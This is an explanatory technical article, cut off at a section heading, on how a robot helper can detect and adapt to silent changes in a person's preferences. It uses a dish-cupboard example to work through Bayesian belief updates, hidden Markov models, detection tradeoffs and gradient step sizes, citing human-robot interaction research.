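# How a robot can adapt its model of a person when the person's preference changes without being communicated

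## A robot's model of a person, and what a silent change of preference is

A robot that helps someone with a task needs to know how that person wants it done. Often nobody can program this in advance, because people want different things. Two people may load the same dishwasher in opposite ways, for example. The robot therefore has to learn from the person it is helping. Researchers in human-robot interaction usually treat this as a problem of hidden information. The person has a reward in mind, meaning a score for how well each outcome suits them, and the robot tries to make that score high without knowing what it is. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) calls this the leader-assistant model. The robot can see the person's behaviour, and inferring the reward that best explains it is called inverse reinforcement learning.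 The robot's human model consists of its current estimate of what the person wants and its assumption about how those wants lead to behaviour.

Most of this work assumes that the person's preference is fixed. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, note that people's objectives can change from one day to the next, but hold the objective constant in their equations. That simplification is reasonable for a robot arm carrying one mug to one table, but less so for a robot that shares a kitchen with someone for a year. In that time the person's preferences are likely to change, or be "non-stationary", and the person may well not mention it. A silent change is a change of preference that the person does not announce and that shows only in what they do.

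### Preferences, beliefs and corrections

For example, a person and a robot might put dishes away together in a cupboard with a high shelf and a low shelf. The person prefers the high shelf at first, and each placement matches the current preference with probability 0.8. Later the person comes to prefer the low shelf but doesn't say so. From then on, about four dishes in five go on the low shelf, and the robot can learn of the change only from where the dishes go.

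A preference is usually written as a set of weights on features of the outcome. Losey and colleagues score each state of the task by multiplying each feature, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding the results. For their mug-carrying robot, the features include the cup's angle and its distance from the table, and the weights represent how much the person cares about each. The cupboard needs only one feature, height, which is 1 for the high shelf and 0 for the low one. A positive weight θ means the person wants dishes high, a negative weight means they want them low, and the size of θ represents how much it matters to them.

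Since the robot cannot see θ, it can keep a belief, which is a probability for each preference the person might have. Suppose it starts at 50 per cent for "high". Bayes' rule raises this to 80 per cent after one dish on the high shelf, 94 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three, and each dish on the low shelf undoes one step. The robot can instead keep only the most probable value of θ, as Losey and colleagues do because a full belief over many continuous weights takes too long to compute while somebody is pushing on the arm. But this estimate is "high" after one dish on the high shelf and still "high" after fifty, so it doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Something else must therefore determine how far a surprising dish moves the estimate, typically a step size that the designer picks.

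Some of the person's actions are corrections, which undo or alter what the robot did. For example, the robot puts a bowl on the high shelf and the person moves it to the low one. Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024) simulate almost exactly this scene in *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*. Older controllers for robot arms treated a person's push as a disturbance. The arm gave way, then went back to its planned path as soon as the person let go. Losey and colleagues argue that people mostly push because the robot is doing the wrong thing, so the push is evidence about the reward and should change what the robot does next.

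This evidence is ambiguous, though. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop also drags it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could be what the person meant. In one of their tests, a harmless cup stood next to the laptop. None of the models they trained on corrections to the arm learned that only the laptop mattered. When they kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead, one model came close. Similarly, a bowl moved from the cupboard's high shelf to the low one may also have moved closer to the sink and away from the glasses, so a robot can notice a change at the right moment and still learn the wrong new preference.

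### How a preference leads to action

The 0.8 in the example stands for noisily rational choice: people usually, but not always, pick the action that serves their preference. The standard formula is

P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward of the action).

The probability of each action is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. With two shelves, this gives P(high) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), where β measures how consistently the person chooses. *Impact of Attitude and Bounded Rationality on Collective Behavioral Transitions* (2026) explains the two extremes in a model of social behaviour. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either option, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the better one. With θ = 1, the person puts 62 per cent of dishes on the preferred shelf when β is 0.5 and 95 per cent when β is 3. The 80 per cent in the example corresponds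 to β = ln 4, about 1.39.

Two consequences of the formula matter for silent change. First, slips are more common when they matter less, because the probabilities depend on the gap in reward between the options. Second, β and θ enter only as a product, so a careless person with a strong preference and a careful person with a weak one can make the same choices. Losey and colleagues leave β out and let the size of the weights also represent how noisy the person's choices are. Elsewhere the usual practice is to fix β as a constant for overall noisiness, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with training language models on human ratings. Either way, if the person's hit rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent because they are tired, the robot will conclude that they care less about the high shelf.

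*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential from an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, regardless of which other actions are available. For three actions a, b and c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so the function that turns differences in value into ratios has to turn sums into products. If better actions must also be more probable, only the exponential qualifies. With just two actions, the argument does not apply and any increasing function would work, so the two-shelf cupboard does not test the assumption.

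Suppose the cupboard gets a second high shelf, exactly as good as the first. The formula now divides the dishes among the three shelves in the ratio 4 : 4 : 1 and predicts that 89 per cent will go high instead of 80, although nothing about the person has changed. Pitis says the assumption fails when actions are similar or correlated. He also uses his axioms to say how an artificial agent ought to choose, not how people do choose. The rule is a convenient approximation of human behaviour.

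### Four kinds of change that look alike

Apart from mistakes and sore shoulders, four quite different changes in what the person wants could lead them to put several dishes in a row on the low shelf.

A switch is an abrupt change of preference. The person wants the high shelf for one dish and the low shelf for the next, and the probability of a high placement drops from 0.8 to 0.2 between the two dishes.

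In drift, the preference changes gradually, with the weight θ falling from 1 through 0 to −1 over several weeks. At 0, the person has no preference and places dishes at random, so there is no particular dish at which the preference changed. The behaviour of people who are still learning what they like can also drift, even though what would satisfy them stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models such a person, whose estimate of their own reward converges over time on a fixed true reward.

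Some preferences are stable but depend on context. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kate, whose favourite drink is Coke. On the second day the robot brings her a Coke, and she objects that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but she has switched to coffee. The two days look the same to the robot, because each time it served the drink it remembered and got a complaint. After the second day, though, it should keep Coke for when she isn't sleepy and add the condition for tea, whereas after the third it should remove the old entry.

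*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) builds this distinction into the reward. A person may be happy for the robot to reach over a cold stove, want some distance once it warms up, and want more when it is hot. The person's concern for safety stays the same, but the stove's temperature changes how much distance counts. The method therefore keeps the weights fixed and lets the context reshape the features, so every distance from the stove scores the same when it is off. With simulated users, this took about a tenth as many questions about preferences as the methods it was compared with. In the kitchen, someone might put breakable dishes high whenever a grandchild visits. To a robot that does not register the grandchild, the person's preference would appear to switch twice per visit.

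The fourth kind is a change of goal within one task. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) studies people who start one recipe and finish another, such as switching from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. Some of what the robot has already done remains useful, since both recipes need fruit and yogurt. At the cupboard, the person might stop putting dishes away and start laying the table, taking plates down from their preferred shelf. Their shelf preference hasn't changed, and it will matter again the next time they put dishes away.

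The line between a short-lived change of preference and a stable preference that depends on mood is not sharp. *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults* (2024) reports on residents who met a care robot on several different days. Some had fairly constant preferences. Others insisted that they had no need to talk to the robot and then, once it was there, wanted it to stay and chat. Either description could fit this second group, and which is more useful depends partly on whether the robot can detect the mood.

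### Why people do not say so

Sometimes people can't tell a robot that their preference has changed. Ghose and colleagues describe a mason who is laying bricks with a robot's help when a rainstorm drives the crew indoors to put up drywall. The mason can't tell the robot to stop mixing mortar because of the machinery and the hearing protection, so the robot has to infer this from seeing him reach for drywall screws. Ghose and colleagues list physical, situational and cognitive limits on communication, and add that people struggle to put their goals into words in complicated tasks. Someone carrying an armful of plates is in a similar position to the mason. Even when people can explain a change, moving one bowl is often less effort than explaining a new system for bowls. Newman and colleagues expect that people may state a preference at the start and then let it drift, or change it entirely,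 without saying so.

The person may also not have noticed that their preference changed. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind participants used a guide robot over repeated sessions and often revised their first opinions about when it should deal with other people on their behalf. What they did early on did not always match what they later preferred. If the robot had asked them in the first session, they would have given an honest answer that was soon out of date.

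### How often preferences change

Few studies have measured this. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected the best figures, reported in *HorizonBench*, to build a test for chat assistants. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. They also named something new they expected to do before the next survey, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those too. Two weeks later, they said whether the event had happened and rated the same six again.

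The researchers had all six ratings from before and after for 470 events that had happened or were under way. They counted an event as changing preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By that standard, 17.5 per cent of the events changed preferences (95 per cent confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9), and the ratings that moved shifted by 3.64 points on average. A rating of 6 that falls by that much ends up between 2 and 3, on the other side of neutral.

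The rate depends heavily on how large a shift must be to count. It is 69.6 per cent with a threshold of one point, 45.7 per cent with two points, and 6.6 per cent with four points. Small shifts after an event are therefore normal, and outright reversals are uncommon but not rare.

The 17.5 per cent is a rate per event, so it does not measure how many preferences change in a week. The participants picked the six preferences because they thought the event might affect them, which should have raised the rate. People's ratings also vary somewhat when nothing has happened, and the estimate does not subtract that variation. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training. Most importantly, Li and colleagues collected ratings and did not study people working with robots, so it is unclear how a three-point change in a rating would affect where someone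 puts the plates.

### Two ways to be wrong

A robot that faces silent changes can err by keeping an outdated preference or by adopting a false one. An outdated preference is hard for the robot to detect because it has a clear memory of what the person likes, so nothing prompts it to ask. Liang and colleagues call such a robot "confidently wrong". Language models have the same weakness. Li and colleagues gave two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations that bore on a changed preference, including the one that mentioned the life event behind it. Choosing from five replies, GPT-6 Astra picked the one that suited the user's current preference 27 per cent of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon did so 58 per cent of the time. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively.

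The opposite error is a false alarm, where the robot concludes that the preference changed when it did not. Guarding against false alarms lengthens the detection delay, the number of actions between a real change and the robot's recognition of it. This tradeoff is easy to calculate in the cupboard example. Suppose the robot infers a change once a fixed number of dishes in a row have gone on the "wrong" shelf.

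| Dishes in a row before the robot changes its mind | Average delay after a real switch | Average wait until a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 dishes | 5 dishes |
| 2 | 2.8 dishes | 30 dishes |
| 3 | 4.8 dishes | 155 dishes |
| 4 | 7.2 dishes | 780 dishes |

More sophisticated rules can improve on these results, but any rule that sees only the dishes must still trade slower adaptation for fewer false alarms. Which row is best depends on how much each error bothers the person. If the robot keeps an outdated preference, the person has to move the same bowl every evening, but if it changes its model too readily, one carelessly placed plate can make it put the next one in the wrong place. The choice depends just as much on how often preferences change. If this person switches shelves about once in 200 dishes, a robot that reacts to every surprise will raise about 40 false alarms for each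 real change, while one that waits for three surprises in a row will raise one or two.

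## Keeping a belief over preferences that allows for change

A robot that waits for three surprising dishes in a row restarts its count whenever a dish goes on the usual shelf. This wastes evidence. If the usual shelf is the high one, the sequence low, low, high, low, low also suggests that the preference has changed. A robot that keeps a belief over preferences can use every dish. How well this works after an uncommunicated change depends on what the robot assumes about change, and the simplest use of Bayes' rule assumes that preferences never change.

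### Why a belief in a fixed preference gets stuck

The belief is easiest to follow as odds. The person puts a dish on the preferred shelf with probability 0.8 and on the other with probability 0.2, so each dish on the high shelf multiplies the odds of "high" by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each dish on the low shelf divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, ten dishes on the high shelf bring the odds of "high" to 4^10, or about a million to one. If the person then starts to prefer the low shelf, the robot needs to see ten dishes placed there to return to even odds, and two more before it is 90 per cent sure of "low".

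In practice the robot needs more dishes, because the person still sometimes places one against their preference. On average, the lead of high placements over low ones grows by 0.6 per dish before the switch and shrinks by 0.6 per dish afterwards. A robot that watched 200 dishes before the switch will therefore need about 200 more before the two counts are equal again. This evidence inertia means that the longer the robot has observed someone, the longer it takes to detect that their preference has changed.

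The arithmetic is correct for a preference that cannot change. The order of the dishes then carries no information, so ten high placements followed by ten low ones give the same estimate as twenty that alternate. But the order is what shows that a preference has switched. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in robots that treat a person's intention as a single unchanging variable. Their estimate can settle too early, before the person moves on to the next part of the task.

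### Adding a chance of change

The standard remedy is a hidden Markov model, which describes something unobserved that can change at random from one step to the next, and observations that depend only on its current value. Here the preference is unobserved and the dishes are the observations. Before each dish, the robot now allows for the possibility that the preference has just changed. After the dish, it applies Bayes' rule as before.

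Suppose the chance of a change before each dish is 5 per cent. The step before the dish is then

P(high now) = 0.95 × P(high before) + 0.05 × P(low before).

Even if the robot was certain of "high", its belief drops to 0.95 at this point, or odds of 19 to 1, so a long history can no longer build up odds of a million to one. With these numbers, the belief levels off at 0.983 after many dishes on the high shelf, where the gain from each new dish equals the loss from the possibility of change.

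Then a dish goes on the low shelf. Allowing for change lowers the belief from 0.983 to 0.934. Bayes' rule then gives

(0.934 × 0.2) / (0.934 × 0.2 + 0.066 × 0.8) = 0.78.

If the next dish also goes low, the belief falls to 0.75 before the dish and 0.43 after it. With a third low dish, it is 0.44 before and 0.16 after. The small rise from 0.43 to 0.44 reflects the possibility that the person has just changed back. So the robot favours "low" after two contrary dishes and is fairly sure of it after three, whether it has known the person for a week or ten years.

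However, two mistakes in a row now mislead the robot. Someone who still prefers the high shelf will put two dishes in a row on the low one about once every 30 dishes, and each time the robot will briefly favour the wrong shelf. One more dish on the high shelf is enough to take the belief from 0.43 back to 0.76. The same two mistakes would hardly have changed the belief of a robot that assumed a fixed preference.

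### Choosing the chance of change

The 5 per cent was an arbitrary choice, and the robot would behave differently with another value. The table shows how its belief in "high" changes when a long run of high placements is followed by low ones.

| Assumed chance of change per dish | Belief after a long run of high placements | After one low | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
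| 0.5% | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the robot assumes too high a chance that the preference has changed, it forgets too fast. Above 16 per cent, a single contrary dish is enough to change which preference it thinks is more likely, and above 26 per cent it can never become 90 per cent sure of any preference. At 50 per cent, it bases its belief only on the last dish. If the chance is too low, the robot's inertia partly returns, and at zero it returns completely.

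A setting of 0.5 per cent is right for a person who switches once in 200 dishes. The robot then changes its estimate at the fourth contrary dish in a row. It still uses the evidence better than a rule that requires four in a row, because one exception doesn't erase the earlier evidence. Three low dishes, one high and two more low also take its belief below one half. If the robot had assumed 5 per cent for the same person, it would have had six or seven false alarms for every real change.

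The robot's belief also depends on how reliably it assumes the person follows their preference. If it assumes that 90 per cent of placements fit the preference, and still allows a 5 per cent chance of change, two contrary dishes lower its belief to 0.16 instead of 0.43. Overestimating how careful a person is therefore has much the same effect as overestimating how likely their preference is to change.

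Ideally, designers would estimate the chance of change from data. The survey by Li and colleagues gives a rate per life event, which is little help in estimating a rate per dish. A robot could estimate the rate for its own user, but someone who switches once in 200 dishes gives it few changes to learn from, and none of them is labeled. Designers therefore usually set the number by hand.

They also have to decide what counts as a step. With a 5 per cent chance of change per second, the robot would lose nearly all its knowledge of the person's preference within a minute of inactivity. A 5 per cent chance per dish avoids this because the belief stays the same when nobody moves a dish, such as overnight. But it misses changes of mind that happen while the person is away on holiday. One could combine a small chance per dish with another per day, but would then have to guess two numbers.

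### From joystick commands to goals

In assistive robotics, the method goes back to *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018). In the paper, a user steers a robot arm with a joystick towards one of several objects, and the robot helps steer. The robot has to work out which object the user wants, and the user may change their mind on the way.

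The algorithm is the cupboard calculation with more hypotheses and more evidence. At each step, the robot computes for every goal g

new belief in g ∝ (probability of the observations if the goal is g) × Σ (chance of moving from g′ to g) × (old belief in g′),

where the sum runs over all the goals g′ the user might have had a moment ago. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The observations are the arm's distance from each object and, in the fuller version, the joystick commands, which Jain and Argall treat as noisily rational choices. They set the chance of a change by hand to 0.1 per step and divide it equally among the other goals.

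Jain and Argall compared this with two existing approaches near opposite ends of the table above. One, which they call amnesic, uses only the arm's current distance from each object. The other scores the whole path so far, as if it all led to one goal. They report that their method inferred goals better than both and responded well when users changed goals. Ghose and colleagues later used their method as a baseline in a cooking study.

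Jain and Argall's robot also adjusts its help to how confident it is about the person's goal. It measures confidence as the difference in probability between the two most probable goals. Below 30 percentage points it gives no help, and above 90 points it takes its maximum share of the steering, 70 per cent. Their reason is that helping towards the wrong goal can be worse than not helping.

The same rule would make the two-mistake problem at the cupboard much less serious. With a 5 per cent chance of change, the gap is 97 points after a long run of high placements, 56 after one contrary dish and 14 after two. The robot would stop placing dishes after the second mistake and wait, whereas a robot that followed the more probable hypothesis would start using the low shelf. After a third contrary dish, the gap is 67 points in favour of "low", and the robot would resume placing dishes. *Intent-Informed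 Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) uses a similar idea with a belief based on the operator's gaze and the robot's motion. Its controller ranges from leaving everything to the operator, when the belief is spread evenly over the goals, to full autonomy, when the belief is concentrated on one.

A goal in this work is the object someone is reaching for, which may last a few seconds, while a preference for the high shelf may last for years. The equations are the same, but success with goals is only weak evidence that they will work for preferences, because the robot gets a stream of observations during each reach but only one observation for each dish put in the cupboard.

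Many observations can also mislead the robot, because the algorithm multiplies their probabilities together as though each were separate evidence about the goal. If someone carries six plates in one armful and sets them down one by one on the low shelf because it is nearer, they have made one decision, but the robot counts six. With a 5 per cent chance of change, its belief in "high" falls from 0.98 to 0.02. Jain and Argall smooth the joystick commands over two seconds, which reduces the effect of brief corrective movements. The cupboard robot would need something similar, such as counting an armful as one placement.

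### Tracking several intentions at once

People have intentions at more than one level. The person at the cupboard may be putting dishes away or laying the table and, if putting dishes away, may prefer the high or the low shelf. Huang and colleagues arrange these intentions in a tree, where each specific intention belongs to one broader intention, and run the same two-step update at every level.

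Information passes between the levels in both directions. The robot first works out how well each specific intention explains the latest movements. It then averages these results, weighted by how probable each specific intention was beforehand, to find how well each broader intention explains the movements. It updates its belief in the broader intentions and uses that belief to reweight the specific ones. The chance of change can differ between levels, which would suit the kitchen, where people change activity several times a day and shelf preference perhaps once a season. In their own system, Huang and colleagues gave every level a 99 per cent chance of not changing.

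Their robot updates its belief 30 times a second, so even a 1 per cent chance of change per update means one change every 3.3 seconds on average. To keep this flexible belief from making the robot behave erratically, they added waiting times. The robot treats the person as working at a location only after its belief in that location has stayed above 0.8 for two seconds, which filters out a hand that is passing by.

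In a test, a person and a robot arm assembled four pairs of electrical connectors. The person lined up the parts in any order they liked, and the robot inferred the order and pushed the parts together. Sometimes the push failed. The robot could not detect this, so the person had to take hold of the arm and guide it. The robot therefore tracked where the person's hand was heading and whether the person was working alone or wanted to guide the arm.

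A hand that passes close to the arm can look like a request for guidance. When the robot infers a request, it moves towards the hand and switches to a second tree, which checks whether the hand is still approaching. If the hand turns away towards the parts, the robot goes back to work. The same check also covers people who change their mind, such as someone who reached for the arm because they thought a push had failed and then saw that it hadn't.

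Ten people used the system with and without this check. In 54 of 116 trials, there was at least one mistaken or abandoned request. In those trials, people averaged 9 joules of effort on the arm and finished in 178 seconds with the check, compared with 20 joules and 202 seconds without it, though the figures varied widely. Participants rated how well the robot understood whether they wanted to interact at 4.7 out of 5 with the check and 3.7 without. Guiding the arm by hand throughout was much faster, at 64 seconds, but took about 3.6 times as much effort as the system with the check averaged over all trials.

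These results support checking a conclusion after acting on it. They do not show how much the transition step contributed, because the version without the check also used that step. At the cupboard, the robot could do a similar check by putting one dish on the low shelf and seeing whether the person leaves it there.

Huang and colleagues also point out that their robot can only consider intentions that the designer listed in advance. If the person starts keeping the dishes in a drawer, a robot whose only hypotheses are "high" and "low" has no correct one to switch to, however likely it assumes a change to be.

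### Learning when preferences change

So far the chance of change has been the same at every step, but people often change their preferences for a reason. If a glass falls from the high shelf and breaks, the person is more likely than usual to put the next dish on the low shelf. Suppose the robot normally assumes a 0.5 per cent chance of change, but 25 per cent after a breakage. One dish on the low shelf after a breakage then lowers its belief in "high" to 0.43, compared with 0.97 on an ordinary day. Knowing when change is likely lets the robot react quickly after a breakage and still ignore slips the rest of the time.

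Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, try to learn this connection. Their example is driving. A calm driver lets another car merge, gets annoyed when it cuts in sharply, and then wants to drive more competitively. They give each person a small number of preference modes, each with its own weights on features such as speed and distance to other cars. The chance of moving from mode i to mode j depends on what has just happened:

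P(next mode is j) ∝ Gᵢⱼ × exp(Uⱼ(what just happened)).

G is a table where the designer sets how natural each move is. U is a score, learned for each person, of how attractive each mode is to them after a given experience. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues call the two sets of learned weights "reward dynamics".

G can express the kinds of change described earlier. If it allows no moves, the preference is fixed. If it allows every move, the person can switch from any mode to any other. If it allows only moves between neighbouring modes, it describes drift. For the cupboard, one could add a "doesn't mind" mode between "high" and "low" that the person must pass through. A robot with only the two extremes has no good description of someone halfway through a gradual change, so its belief will swing back and forth every few dishes.

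Learning several modes is harder than learning one. Suppose a person has put half of all dishes on each shelf. They may have no preference, or they may have preferred "high" for half the year and "low" for the other half. Only the order of the placements distinguishes these cases. Basu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that comparisons between pairs of options can reveal only a single fixed reward, so they ask questions in sequence. The person watches a short driving scene, chooses between two ways it could continue, and then chooses again from where the first choice led. What happens in one part can change the person's mood in the next.

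In simulations, the method recovered both sets of weights even when the simulated users answered noisily, although it was slow to learn the rule for changing modes. The study with ten people gave little sign of two modes. For each participant, the average rewards under the two learned modes differed by only 6 to 12 per cent. Participants liked the driving the method produced, but what they had just seen did not significantly affect which mode's driving they preferred. Basu and colleagues suggest that acceptable driving leaves little room for different preferences and that their simulator may not have made anyone angry. The participants' preferences may also not have changed much, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

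The model Basu and colleagues used is also limited when preferences change silently. To simplify the calculation, they used two modes and set G so that every move was equally natural. As a result, the next mode depends only on what has just happened, not on the current mode. This describes a preference that responds to context better than one that lasts until something changes it. Their data also came from answers to questions, which a robot that only watches does not get.

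*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan et al., 2026) replaces the short list of modes with a continuous range of weights. In its method, Dynamic Preference Inference, a neural network reads the last few states of the task and outputs a probability distribution over weights on objectives such as speed, safety and saving energy. The agent draws several weightings from this distribution and acts on the one with the highest predicted value. Training pulls the distribution towards a neutral starting point, so the weights move away from it only when the recent evidence is strong enough.

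They tested it in simulated tasks where conditions change suddenly. In a maze with shifting deadlines, hazards and energy costs, their agent reached the goal in 59 per cent of attempts. An agent with fixed weights reached it in about 1 per cent, and one that used a hand-written weighting for each type of event almost never succeeded. In a simpler task of queuing for food, the new method succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts and the best alternative in 25 per cent.

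However, the weights in these experiments are the agent's own. The maze contains no person, and the agent judges a weighting by how well its recent results score under it. Cao and colleagues want the agent to stop giving weight to objectives it currently can't reach. This is sensible for an agent that sets its own priorities, but would be a serious error for a robot trying to learn someone else's. A robot that finds the low shelf easier to reach would get better results there and could conclude that the person wants dishes on it. Using the method at the cupboard would require judging each weighting by how probable it makes the person's choices, and the maze experiments don't show how well that would work.

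### How long learning can take

A designer may want to know in advance how long a robot could be wrong about someone. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by treating the learner as a dynamical system. Its state is the robot's current belief together with the person's position, and the person's actions are the inputs that change that state. The designer can then work out which beliefs the person's actions could lead to, and how soon.

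In most of their examples, the target is 90 per cent confidence in the right answer. The best case is the sequence of actions that gets the robot there fastest, as if the person were trying to help, and the worst case is the sequence that delays it longest. They calculate both backwards from the target, working out how close the system can get to it from each possible state in the time left.

The worst case needs a restriction, because a person who may do anything can mislead the robot for ever. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore allow only actions whose probability, given what the person really wants, meets a threshold. The worst case can depend heavily on that threshold. For example, a cupboard robot might start with even odds on whether a person prefers the high shelf or the low one. If the person prefers the low shelf, in the best case the robot is 94 per cent sure of this after two dishes.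 With a threshold above 0.2, the person is not allowed to use the high shelf, so the worst case is also two dishes. With a threshold of 0.2 or lower, the person may use the high shelf every time, and the worst case is infinite. The worst case is therefore only as reliable as the choice of threshold, though the jump need not be so abrupt with richer sets of actions.

They applied the analysis to a self-driving car that turns left at a junction while a human driver approaches from the other side. The human may go straight on or turn. The car can guard against both possibilities throughout, which is safe but slow, or guard against both briefly and then commit to a plan for the more likely one. If it commits before it has learned enough, it may crash.

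| When the car commits to one plan | Average distance left to its destination | Average smallest gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.9 m | 0.73 m |
| After 0.33 seconds, chosen by hand | 5.1 to 6.1 m | −1.55 to 0.19 m |
| After the calculated worst-case learning time | 2.3 to 5.3 m | 0.54 to 0.58 m |

The ranges cover cars that started with a correct, evenly split or incorrect belief, and a negative gap means a collision. The car that used the calculated time got closer to its destination than the car that never committed, and its average gap was more than half a metre even when its initial belief was wrong. The gaps varied widely between runs, with standard deviations larger than the averages. Bajcsy and colleagues chose 0.33 seconds to illustrate what an uninformed choice can do, so the comparison doesn't show that all hand-picked times would fail.

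The robot's starting estimate also affects how quickly it learns a preference. In another of their simulations, a robot in a bookshop learned how a pedestrian traded off reaching a goal against keeping away from obstacles. If it began by assuming that the person cared mostly about avoiding obstacles, it needed at least 4.7 seconds to learn that they mainly wanted to reach the goal. Shelves blocked the direct route, so even a person in a hurry had to walk around them, which looked like caution. From a better starting estimate, the robot could learn any of the possible trade-offs within 2.2 seconds.

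These calculations all assume that the person's intention stays fixed while the robot learns it. The belief update for the junction has no transition step, so the learning time measures how long the robot takes to find out what someone wants from a given starting belief, not how long it takes to notice a change. Adding a transition step to the learner could let the approach measure that too. For example, a cupboard robot that has seen ten high placements and assumes a fixed preference needs 12 dishes, in the best case, to become 90 per cent sure of "low". After a hundred high placements, it needs 102. If the robot instead assumes a 5 per cent chance of change per dish, it needs four, however long the history.

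The interaction at the junction lasts about two seconds, and few drivers change their minds in that time. Those who do are a danger to an autonomous car that has already committed, because its plan keeps it safe only if the driver still wants the same thing.

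## Updating the estimate after every correction

A robot can easily keep a belief over two shelves, but 25 objects can be arranged in 25 places, one in each, in about 10^25 ways. The robot can instead keep a single best estimate of the preference and move it a step after each correction. This takes very little computation and doesn't require the designer to specify how often people change their minds, but the best step size still depends on how often they do.

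### The size of the step

The simplest version is a running average. The robot scores each dish x as 1 if it goes on the high shelf and 0 if it goes on the low one, and updates

new estimate = old estimate + a × (x − old estimate),

where a is the step size, between 0 and 1. For the person in the example, the estimate settles around 0.8 before the switch and around 0.2 after it. The robot uses the high shelf while the estimate is above one half.

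On average, each update removes a fraction a of the remaining error, so a fraction (1 − a)^n is left n dishes after a switch. With a larger a, the estimate catches up faster but is also noisier, because every slip moves it further. If single dishes have variance σ², the estimate's variance settles at a value V that satisfies V = (1 − a)²V + a²σ². The first term is the remaining old noise, and the second is the noise from the new dish. Solving for V gives σ² × a / (2 − a).

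| Step size a | Dishes until 90% of the error is gone | Noise variance compared with single dishes | Standard deviation of the estimate at the cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

With a step of 0.1, an estimate of 0.8 is more than three standard deviations above one half, so slips rarely make the robot change shelves. After a real switch, the average estimate crosses one half at the seventh dish. A step of 0.5 removes 90 per cent of the error in four dishes, but a single dish put on the low shelf always brings the estimate to one half or below, so the robot copies whatever the person did last.

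The best step depends on how often the person switches. If they switch every 200 dishes, the squared error starts at 0.6² = 0.36 after each switch and shrinks by a factor of (1 − a)² per dish, which adds up to 0.36 / (a(2 − a)). Averaging this over 200 dishes and adding the lasting noise gives an average squared error that is smallest at a step of about 0.1. The best step is about 0.28 for someone who switches every 20 dishes and about 0.03 for someone who switches every 2,000. If a designer's estimate of the switching rate is off by a factor of ten, the step is therefore off by a factor of only about three.

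A running average uses the evidence less efficiently than a belief does. After a long unbroken run of high placements, a robot with a step of 0.1 needs seven low dishes in a row to switch to the low shelf. For the same person, a robot using a belief with the right chance of change needed four. The belief is faster because it assumes from the start that the person has one of two preferences, with nothing in between. But a running average can follow a preference that drifts. If the share of dishes on the high shelf falls steadily, an estimate with step a trails it by (1 − a) / a dishes. With a step of 0.1, that is nine dishes, which hardly matters over several weeks.

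### From averages to weights

A robot that has to compare many possible outcomes usually needs preference weights, not the share of dishes on a shelf. A gradient update works out which change in the weights would make the person's last action more probable, and moves them a step in that direction. For the noisily rational person at the cupboard, with β set to 1, the update is

new θ = old θ + a × (x − P(high)).

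The term in brackets measures how surprising the dish's placement was. If the robot gives the high shelf a probability of 80 per cent, a dish placed there raises θ by 0.2 times the step size, and a dish placed on the low shelf lowers it by 0.8 times the step size. Someone who still prefers the high shelf puts four dishes there for every one on the low shelf, so the changes cancel and θ stays around 1.39. With a step size of 1, one dish on the low shelf lowers θ from 1.39 to 0.59, and a second lowers it to just below zero.

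The same formula limits how much a long history can slow the robot's adaptation, because further dishes on the high shelf add almost nothing to θ as P(high) approaches 1. With a step size of 1, 200 high placements in a row raise θ from 0 to only about 5.3, and six low placements in a row then undo that increase. A robot that assumed the preference was fixed would need about 200 low placements.

With several features, the update changes each weight by the difference between what the person did and what the robot expected. Losey and colleagues update their robot arm's weights in much the same way while a person pushes on it, by comparing the path the push suggests with the path the robot had planned. Because a push is ambiguous, one update can also change weights the person didn't mean to change. Ngui and colleagues describe the responses to this problem. An early method reduced unintended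 learning by updating only the feature that had changed most. A later one, StROL, modified the learning rule to handle noisy and suboptimal corrections better.

### Why the step should not shrink

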